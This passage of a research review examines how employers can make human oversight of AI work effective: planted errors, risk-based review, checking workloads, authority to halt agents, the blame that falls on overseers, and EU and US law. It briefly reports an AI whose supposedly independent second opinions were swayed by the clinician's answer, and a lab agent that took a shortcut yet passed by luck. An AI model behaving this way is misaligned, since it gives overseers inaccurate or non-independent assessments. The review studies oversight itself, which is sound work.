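The closest test with real people comes from visual search. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). Students found more of these targets when the researchers added 50 displays and gave feedback after each, whether the added displays all contained a T and were mixed in with the others, or were inserted as a block in which half did. False alarms stayed around 1% to 2%. Nobody earned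 a bonus, so planted targets seem to work partly by making people expect to find something. They could therefore help with lapses of attention that money doesn't prevent.

The benefit depended on which targets the researchers planted. In a later experiment, 81 people looked for both T and O, and one letter appeared in 80% of the planted displays. Detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for that letter and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other, though the second increase could be due to chance. People also spent about 5% longer on displays without a target.

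An office that plants only arithmetic errors may therefore train its staff to look for arithmetic errors. The online workers who checked emissions figures already caught most of these but missed most errors that broke a rule. An employer would do better to plant the kinds of errors that people tend to miss.

### Is it fair to test workers covertly?

Airports have used planted targets for years. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Airports also use the results to identify officers who miss too many of these images. Some of the images look artificial, which may make them less useful.

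Workers can reasonably object that an employer who plants errors is deceiving them and recording how they respond. They may take the practice as a sign of distrust, and it takes time away from real cases. But the scheme doesn't require much secrecy. The bonus can motivate only workers who know that planted errors exist, so the employer needs to hide only which outputs contain them. It can announce how many there will be, agree in advance how it will use the results, and reveal each planted error as soon as the worker has dealt with it, as airport systems do when an officer spots one.

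Monthly scores based on few planted errors are also unreliable. A worker who catches 80% of planted errors in the long run and sees 20 a month has about a two-in-three chance of scoring below 70% in at least one month of the year through bad luck alone. Becker and colleagues describe a rule under which airport screeners who fall below a monthly standard must retrain. With so few tests, such a rule would send many competent people to retraining. Pooling results over a longer period would be fairer, and workers would probably accept the tests more readily if the purpose were to develop their skills.

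### A compulsory way of working with AI

Employers can also prescribe how people work. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Microsoft researchers Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) tested this with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. The employees worked in pairs, and each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the company. Everyone had Microsoft's Copilot. Half the pairs could use it however they liked, while the others had to meet on a video call, talk the plan through and have Copilot draft it from the transcript.

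The people who had followed the protocol then received "partnership training", which taught them to treat AI as a thought partner and refine its output through conversation. The others received standard training in Copilot's features. After the training, each person wrote a response to concerns about AI's effects on privacy, jobs and energy use.

| | Free use, then standard training | Protocol, then partnership training |
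|---|---|---|
| Pairs that produced a plan | 93 of 97 | 71 of 97 |
| Average score of the plans, out of 22 | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| People who submitted a response | 123 of 194 | 87 of 194 |
| Average score of the responses, out of 20 | 17.3 | 18.1 |
| Perfect scores, as a share of responses | 62% | 77% |
| Perfect scores, as a share of everyone assigned | 39% | 35% |

Pairs using the protocol produced fewer plans, and their plans scored lower. The AI that graded the plans tended to favour longer documents, but a gap of 3.3 points remained after adjusting for length. The protocol pairs worked in the afternoon and the others in the morning, but tiredness alone is unlikely to explain the gap, which was about three times the largest time-of-day effects in earlier research.

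Part of the trouble was practical, since 23 of the 62 protocol pairs that produced a plan and reported how they had worked never managed to meet. But even the 22 pairs that followed the protocol fully averaged 12.5 points, compared with 17.2 for pairs that worked freely. Participants rated the experience about the same in both groups, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem.

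The training had no clear effect on the average score. A larger share of the training group's responses received full marks, but the researchers decided to look at perfect scores only after seeing that two-thirds of all responses had one. People assigned to the training were also less likely to submit a response, and slightly less likely to write a perfect one. The protocol may have tired or frustrated some of them before the training began.

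Neither task measured how well people catch AI errors, so this is only indirect evidence about oversight. But it gives employers good reason to try a checking procedure on a few teams before requiring it, especially if it needs two busy people to be free at once.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Requiring a single step is less intrusive than prescribing a whole workflow. The most researched step is having workers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Judge first, then ask* summarises a comparison across ten datasets in which this order beat seeing the AI's judgement first by 4.45 percentage points.

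Having people make their own judgement before they see the algorithm's advice doesn't always help. In a laboratory experiment from *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, teams that received the advice earlier made better predictions because they adopted it more readily, but they put less effort into working out together what drove the outcome. Early advice should help most when the algorithm is better than the people, while an independent judgement is more valuable when people can see something the algorithm misses.

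The AI's judgement has to be independent too. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial in which an AI gave clinicians either a first or a second opinion. The AI was told to analyse the case before considering the clinician's view, but the transcripts suggested that the clinician's answer influenced its second opinions. Software can prevent this by withholding the worker's answer until the AI has submitted its own.

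Judging every case before consulting the AI can cancel out the time it saves, as the graders in Faas and colleagues' workshops found, but it may reassure the public where people care who decides. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about imagined consultations were wary of doctors who used AI for diagnosis, unless the doctor had first made an independent assessment.

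### Reviewing the risky cases

Sending people only the cases most likely to contain an error saves time. It should also help them pay attention, because errors are more common among the cases they see. The strongest field evidence comes from breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read each scan. In the Swedish MASAI trial, according to Lund University, an AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the AI also marked suspicious areas.

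The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this system or to the usual two readers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists using the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and did 44% less reading. False positives did not rise significantly. Cancers appeared between screenings in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, 2026), which suggests that the system wasn't missing more dangerous tumours.

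The AI's marks probably account for much of the extra detection, since reading fewer scans twice can't by itself reveal more cancers. The risk score probably accounts for the saved work. The trial tested the two together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A radiologist still looked at every scan, which is safer than leaving low-risk cases entirely to software.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets low-risk code changes go ahead without waiting for a human reviewer. Each change has to pass eligibility rules, a risk-score check, an AI review and automatic tests. The system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged about 331,000. The merged changes caused serious incidents a fiftieth as often as other changes, and engineers later reversed them a third as often.

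Those rates don't show that the software reviews code better than people do, because the software selects the changes least likely to cause trouble. The time saved is also unclear. Median review time was 35% shorter than for changes that people reviewed, but the paper reports that the median time to finish a change fell by "over 330%", which is impossible if taken literally. Review by colleagues also spreads knowledge of the code, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that more automation could reduce this benefit.

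Risk scores always let some errors through. Adams and colleagues give the example of a score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one, but 40% of the harmful changes are unflagged and nobody reads them. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged changes would show whether the score still works. A second AI may not be an adequate substitute for this review because, as *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) points out, it is unclear what independent evidence remains when one model approves another's work.

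Reviewers can use a risk score to decide which cases to open, but the score doesn't identify what is wrong with each case. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of American food assistance payments, compares risk scores with AI that flags a specific suspected error. Specific flags should make each check quicker, but they cover only the kinds of error that the AI can detect, such as faulty data entry.

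An employer can also have people review only part of each case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) splits the review of 3,408 scientific papers into ten aspects, such as originality and rigour. An AI's assessments of all ten predicted a paper's final score almost as well when combined with human judgements on the three most useful aspects as with human judgements on all ten. Human judgement was most useful on aspects where it affected the score and was hard to predict from the AI's assessment. If an AI is always too generous by the same amount, the employer can subtract that amount from its scores instead of assigning a reviewer. The result is provisional because the researchers used another AI to extract the human judgements from old reviews.

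### Workload caps, checking time and second reviewers

Limiting how many cases each person reviews works only if the employer also limits how much the AI produces. Suppose ten reviewers each have three protected hours a day for checking, and each check takes five minutes. They can check 360 outputs a day. If the AI produces 500 a day, either 140 go unchecked or the average check shrinks to 3.6 minutes.

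Meta caps the number of changes that each automated source can merge in a day without human review. Sources with a good safety record can merge up to 2,000, and any source that has caused a serious incident in the past 60 days loses its eligibility. The caps are meant to stop one source from flooding the system, but Adams and colleagues did not test them separately. None of these studies randomly varied the number of cases or agents per person, or the time set aside for checking, so employers have no good basis for choosing a particular limit.

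The value of a second reviewer depends on whether the two reviewers miss different errors. If each catches 40% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 64%. Suppose instead that half the errors are obvious, each reviewer independently catches 80% of those, and neither can recognise the other half. Each still catches 40% of all errors, but together they catch only 48%. A reviewer with different expertise should therefore help more than another with the same training. Becker and colleagues cite conflicting experiments on whether a second person reduces misses of rare targets.

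An AI can serve as the extra reader if people don't see its answer first. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which an AI read scans independently of two radiologists. A high risk score sent a scan to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The three readers together did better than conventional screening. Unlike MASAI's arrangement, this one saves no initial reading time, but it keeps the radiologists' first judgements independent.

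### Authority to act on what a reviewer finds

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that overseeing an AI agent requires knowing what it can and can't do, observing its actions, controlling what it may do, and being able to intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. In the systems they observed, developers tended to provide buttons and approval prompts but neglected to help people understand the agent and observe its actions.

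Passi and Singh spent time in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on research tasks. Their examples show what three practices of oversight can catch and what each one costs:

- **Auditing afterwards.** An agent had to compare how a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used a single fly to represent the group, and by luck its answer was close enough to pass. The scientists discovered this only by reviewing its steps. Such reviews can be slow. In another study, five agents exchanged 7,230 words to answer one trivia question, which would take about 29 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.
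- **Monitoring live.** A researcher used a simple graph to check that a fly's left and right legs alternated, as they should when it walks. If they didn't, something had already gone wrong. The graph took seconds to read, but it could still look plausible if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame.
- **Steering beforehand.** The scientists could give the agent brief instructions or spell out the method. Brief instructions left more room for wrong assumptions, while detailed ones required the scientists to do much of the thinking that they had hoped to delegate.

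Passi and Singh recommend that employers specify who may halt an agent, revoke its access, demand a rerun or contest a result. They also want employers to provide time, training and staff for this work instead of adding it to a full workload. The advice fits the failures in Poland's job centres and Australia's Robodebt scheme, and the evidence from Alibaba that stepping in early may help. But Passi and Singh didn't compare workplaces that follow their advice with workplaces that don't.

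Evidence on feedback is also thin. In Becker and colleagues' experiment with two letters, people who received feedback on planted targets found 75% of the real targets, compared with 68% for those who didn't. However, the gap was similar in the part of the experiment where nobody received feedback, so the feedback group may have been better at the task anyway.

### How the conditions compare

Almost none of these studies measured autonomy, so the autonomy column mostly lists what each condition requires of workers. A dash marks an effect the studies didn't measure.

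| Condition | Errors caught | Output | Autonomy | Main trade-off | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for solving cases alone when the AI is unsure | Accuracy up 1 point, perhaps by chance | About 5% fewer right answers | — | Care against speed | Weak: one online experiment |
| Random audits | — | — | — | Measures errors well but motivates poorly when they are rare | Theory only |
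| Planted errors | Up 8 points for the commonly planted target | Slower, with extra cases to check | — | Attention against trust | Moderate for visual search, untested on AI output |
| Compulsory protocol | — | Fewer and worse documents | Less choice of method | Consistency against flexibility | Moderate: field experiment with flaws |
| Partnership training | — | No clear change in average quality | — | Training time against an uncertain gain | Weak: many people submitted nothing |
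| Judging before seeing the AI | Mixed results on accuracy | Slower | Less choice of order | Independence against time | Mixed |
| Review based on risk | 29% more cancers found | 44% less reading | — | Saved time against unseen errors | Strong for breast screening, weaker elsewhere |
| Caps and protected checking time | — | — | — | Careful checks against volume | None |
| Second reviewer | Mixed results | Up to twice the checking time | — | Coverage against cost | Mixed |
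| Authority to halt, rerun or contest | — | — | More control over decisions | Control against delay | Weak: fieldwork without a comparison |

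## Who answers for a missed error, and what do law and worker participation change?

Once an overseer has the authority to stop an AI, others can blame them for failing to do so. That blame is fair if the overseer could have prevented the harm, but not if the employer provided a stop button without the time or information needed to know when to press it.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who operate automated systems can take the blame for failures over which they had only limited control. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology by leaving the blame with the operator.

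One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Early headlines blamed human error. Operators had shut off pumps supplying cooling water because they thought there was too much of it. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of faulty software. Investigators had spent months on the accidents and traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard about them. Elish relies on a few famous accidents and their coverage in the American press, so the paper shows how blame can fall on the wrong party but not how often it does.

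### Was Uber's safety driver a crumple zone?

Soon after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, the city's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors declined to charge the company. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

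The NTSB's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is detailed enough to check Vasquez's position against the four requirements for an effective overseer.

| Requirement | What Vasquez had | What made the job harder |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A brake and a steering wheel, and two to four seconds in which an attentive driver could have reacted | Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking |
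| Epistemic access | A clear view of the pedestrian under street lights | The car detected an obstacle 5.6 seconds before impact but showed no alert |
| Self-control | Three weeks of training and 73 earlier trips on the route | Uber had removed the second operator from its cars about five months earlier |
| Fitting intentions | A rule against using phones | Supervisors rarely looked at the videos that would have revealed phone use |

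Vasquez therefore had the power and the information to prevent the crash, so the blame was not entirely misplaced. The defence lawyers said Vasquez was looking at work messages, not at the television show streaming on another phone, but looking at messages would also have meant looking away from the road.

Uber had means of preventing the crash that Vasquez lacked. Volvo built the car, and in its simulations the car's own emergency braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations. Uber had also caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year, so it knew that operators got distracted. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing one. Only Vasquez faced criminal punishment, which makes this a partial case of a moral crumple zone.

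After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and installed cameras that alert operators who look away for several seconds. The cameras also report the lapse to a supervisor. That is surveillance, but unlike an occasional review of old videos, it warns the operator in time to prevent an accident.

### When overseers feel responsible

Software that narrows an overseer's choices can also change how responsible the overseer feels. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with seven seconds to choose an action in each. An AI left them six, four, two or one of the six possible actions and greyed out the rest as unsafe. The correct action was always available in the first nine emergencies, but in the tenth every action led to a crash.

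People with only one action available felt less responsible for the drone crash than the others did. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. The single-action group also made the most accurate decisions. Reducing the choice to four or two actions brought no detectable improvement, so the software made the drone safer only when it removed the choice entirely.

People who had a choice of actions felt more responsible for the final crash, even though nobody could have prevented it. This suggests that a worker can feel responsible because of options that make no difference. However, people with more options also made more mistakes in the earlier rounds, and they may have been thinking of those crashes when they answered. It is also unclear whether people with one option shifted the blame to the AI. The paper's abstract reports no change in how responsible people held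 the AI, but its results include a significant difference between people with one option and people with six.

### How outsiders assign blame

A professional who wrongly overrules an AI may be judged more harshly than one who had no AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in imagined lawsuits. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain.

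| What the jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding and the radiologist disagreed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Hindsight may explain part of the difference, because jurors who know the AI was right may find it hard to imagine reasonable grounds for doubting it. They don't see the many times a radiologist rightly dismisses a false alarm.

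The radiologist's routine also affected the verdict in a second experiment by the same research group. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 people, acting as jurors, read about a radiologist who missed bleeding on a scan and rejected an AI's correct warning. When the radiologist read the scan only once, with the warning already visible, nearly 75% found a failure in the duty of care. That share was 53% when the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the warning, even though the radiologist missed the bleeding both times.

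### Defensive checking and defensive compliance

These verdicts give professionals a reason to protect themselves in ways that don't help the people they serve. One way is defensive checking: ordering a test or repeating a review mainly to have evidence in their defense if the case goes wrong.

Suppose that ordering another scan is $100 worth of trouble for a radiologist, that losing a lawsuit costs them $100,000, and that every missed bleed leads to a lawsuit. If jurors side with the patient half the time, a self-interested radiologist orders the scan when the chance of a bleed is above 0.2%. If an AI warning raises the chance of losing to 75%, the threshold drops to 0.13%. The radiologist then orders more scans for patients who are almost certainly well, even if the warning gives them no new information. Grayson Baird, who worked on both juror experiments, told Penn State that patients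 bear the anxiety and discomfort.

Defensive compliance means following the AI against one's own judgement because disagreement would be harder to defend. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) found that it could reduce a doctor's risk of being held liable. They presented 1,202 American adults with a case in which a cancer patient had come to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated the reasonableness of the doctor's decision from one to seven.

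| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and choosing the standard dose raised it by 0.29. A doctor who was confident that a patient needed an unusual dose would therefore be in the weakest position if the AI recommended the standard one. Tacconelli and colleagues also tested 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts in such cases. These doctors, too, rated a doctor who accepted standard advice as more reasonable than one who rejected it.

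In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, three of 20 interviewees worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI's recommendation, and two thought AI could help them justify their decisions. But none of these studies observed professionals acting differently because they feared legal consequences. The juror experiments used short written cases with no lawyers, witnesses or deliberation, so real verdicts might differ less.

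The results suggest two easy precautions. An employer can record the worker's own judgement before showing the AI's, and it can keep figures on how often the AI is wrong, so that a later investigator doesn't assume a worker who disagreed with the AI was careless.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act divides the duty of oversight between the company that supplies a high-risk AI system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.

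Under Article 26, the organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

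The list of high-risk uses covers software that evaluates workers' performance, but not AI that proposes payouts on claims for spoiled food. An insurance claims handler would therefore have a right to know about software that scores them, but Article 26 wouldn't entitle them to training to oversee the AI that proposes payouts.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions exist, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but the organisation must then let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Adding a person who approves everything may not avoid the rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision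 if a lender relies on it heavily.

The Platform Work Directive covers people who work through digital platforms, such as food couriers. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Under the directive, only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for a review of important decisions, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline human overseers for doing their job, which includes overriding the software. The AI Act has no equivalent protection, although an overseer who fears punishment for overrides may need it as much as training.

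European law also limits what employers may monitor. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned most systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Platform Work Directive bars platforms from processing data about private conversations or collecting data while a person isn't working.

### State laws in the United States

American states have mostly written separate rules for each sector. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) describes a new Washington State law that requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision to deny a healthcare benefit. A 2025 Virginia law requires only "human involvement" in important criminal justice decisions, without specifying what that person must be able to do.

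Two California bills from 2026 focus on the workers who oversee AI. One would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. The other would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override AI. An earlier version of the second bill would also have banned performance targets that might pressure workers into accepting the AI's recommendations.

| Rule | Protection for people affected by decisions | Protection for overseers |
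|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A system that people can correct or stop, and notice of its use | Training, authority and support |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A chance to contest a decision and obtain human intervention | None directly |
| Platform Work Directive | A human decision on account closures, and a right to review | Training, authority and protection from dismissal or discipline |
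| Washington's healthcare law | A physician's review before a denial | None that Khan describes |
| California's healthcare liability bill | None directly | Protection from liability for harm caused by AI |

Protecting workers from liability should reduce defensive practices, but it might also weaken their reason to check. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) examine that trade-off in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*. In their economic model, making the user of an AI liable is worthwhile only if it leads the user to supervise the system. Once the AI is accurate enough without supervision, liability should fall on the developer, who then has a reason to improve it further.

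The user in this model chooses whether to buy the AI and how much to supervise it, but an employee often chooses neither. Where the employer sets the workload and training, it is the party that can make supervision effective, which is an argument for holding the employer liable instead of the individual overseer.

### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies and argued that people generally can't provide the oversight they require. Green also argues that such policies make a faulty algorithm look acceptable, because an agency can point to the person who checks it, and let the agency and the supplier avoid responsibility for harm. Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that their form of oversight works. The public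 should then have a say before the agency adopts the algorithm.

Khan describes a loophole in some bills on AI disclosure. A business doesn't have to disclose that it used AI on a document, such as a healthcare record, if a person has reviewed it. A cursory glance might count as review, leaving patients unaware that AI was used.

Defenders of oversight can reply that these are arguments against weak rules. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, agrees that oversight can become "procedural theater", but wants governments to test whether staff still notice the AI's errors after long use and to make sure staff can override it in practice. The AI Act also sets separate requirements for accuracy and risk management, so it doesn't rely on overseers alone. People also sometimes improve on automation, as radiologists might when they have information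 about a patient that the AI lacks.

The reply works only if someone checks the results. The AI Act requires that people can oversee a system effectively, but it sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. An organisation could train its overseers and give them authority without knowing whether they catch any errors. Green's demand for evidence would fix this, and one way to get that evidence is to plant errors and count how many the overseers find.

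### Giving workers a say

Workers can also influence oversight before anything goes wrong, by helping to decide what an AI system does and who sees its records. In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them within a company. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement, or a ruling from a conciliation board, to introduce technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. Since 2021, councils have also been able to bring in an outside expert more easily when they have to assess AI.

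This right depends on monitoring rather than on the use of AI. In 2024 a works council asked a Hamburg labour court to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts. The court refused because the employer couldn't see what staff did in those accounts. But if a company logged every override, its works council could insist that engineers see the log but managers don't, or that nobody uses it for appraisals.

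Unions can negotiate similar limits. Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with film and television studios, the studios cannot require writers to use AI and must disclose any AI-generated material they give a writer. Khan regards union contracts as useful templates for legislation because they reflect how people in a particular workplace use the technology.

Workers can also be involved more directly in design. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* describes workers in sub-Saharan Africa who outlined objects in images to train AI. Their company asked them to test software that automated part of this job. During the tests, the company set no strict targets for their ordinary work and still let them earn bonuses, so they could spend time on suggestions. Most preferred working with the software, although many would rather have done a task by hand than search for the software's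 mistakes. This evidence comes from workers' own accounts, with no comparison group.

Lane, Williams and Broecke (2023) surveyed workers and employers in finance and manufacturing for the OECD. In *The impact of AI on the workplace*, they report that workers were more positive about AI's effects on their performance and working conditions where employers consulted them about new technology. This correlation doesn't show that consultation caused the difference, because employers who consult their staff may also treat them better in other ways or choose better software.

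Stronger evidence, though not about AI, comes from a 1991 Finnish law that gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) compared how these companies and smaller ones changed afterwards. Representation raised productivity slightly, had at most small benefits for job quality and had no effect on how many people quit. Interviews suggested that it mainly helped managers and workers share information and did little to give workers more power.

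Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022) reached a similar conclusion about such laws in Europe generally. Their review, *What Does Codetermination Do?*, found that the laws had either no effect or small positive effects on workers and companies. One explanation they offer is that the laws give workers little real authority. A German works council can veto monitoring software, which is a stronger power than a seat on an advisory council, so these averages may understate what it could achieve. Still, the findings make it unlikely that consultation alone would greatly improve jobs or output, and they give employers little reason to fear that it would slow the company down.
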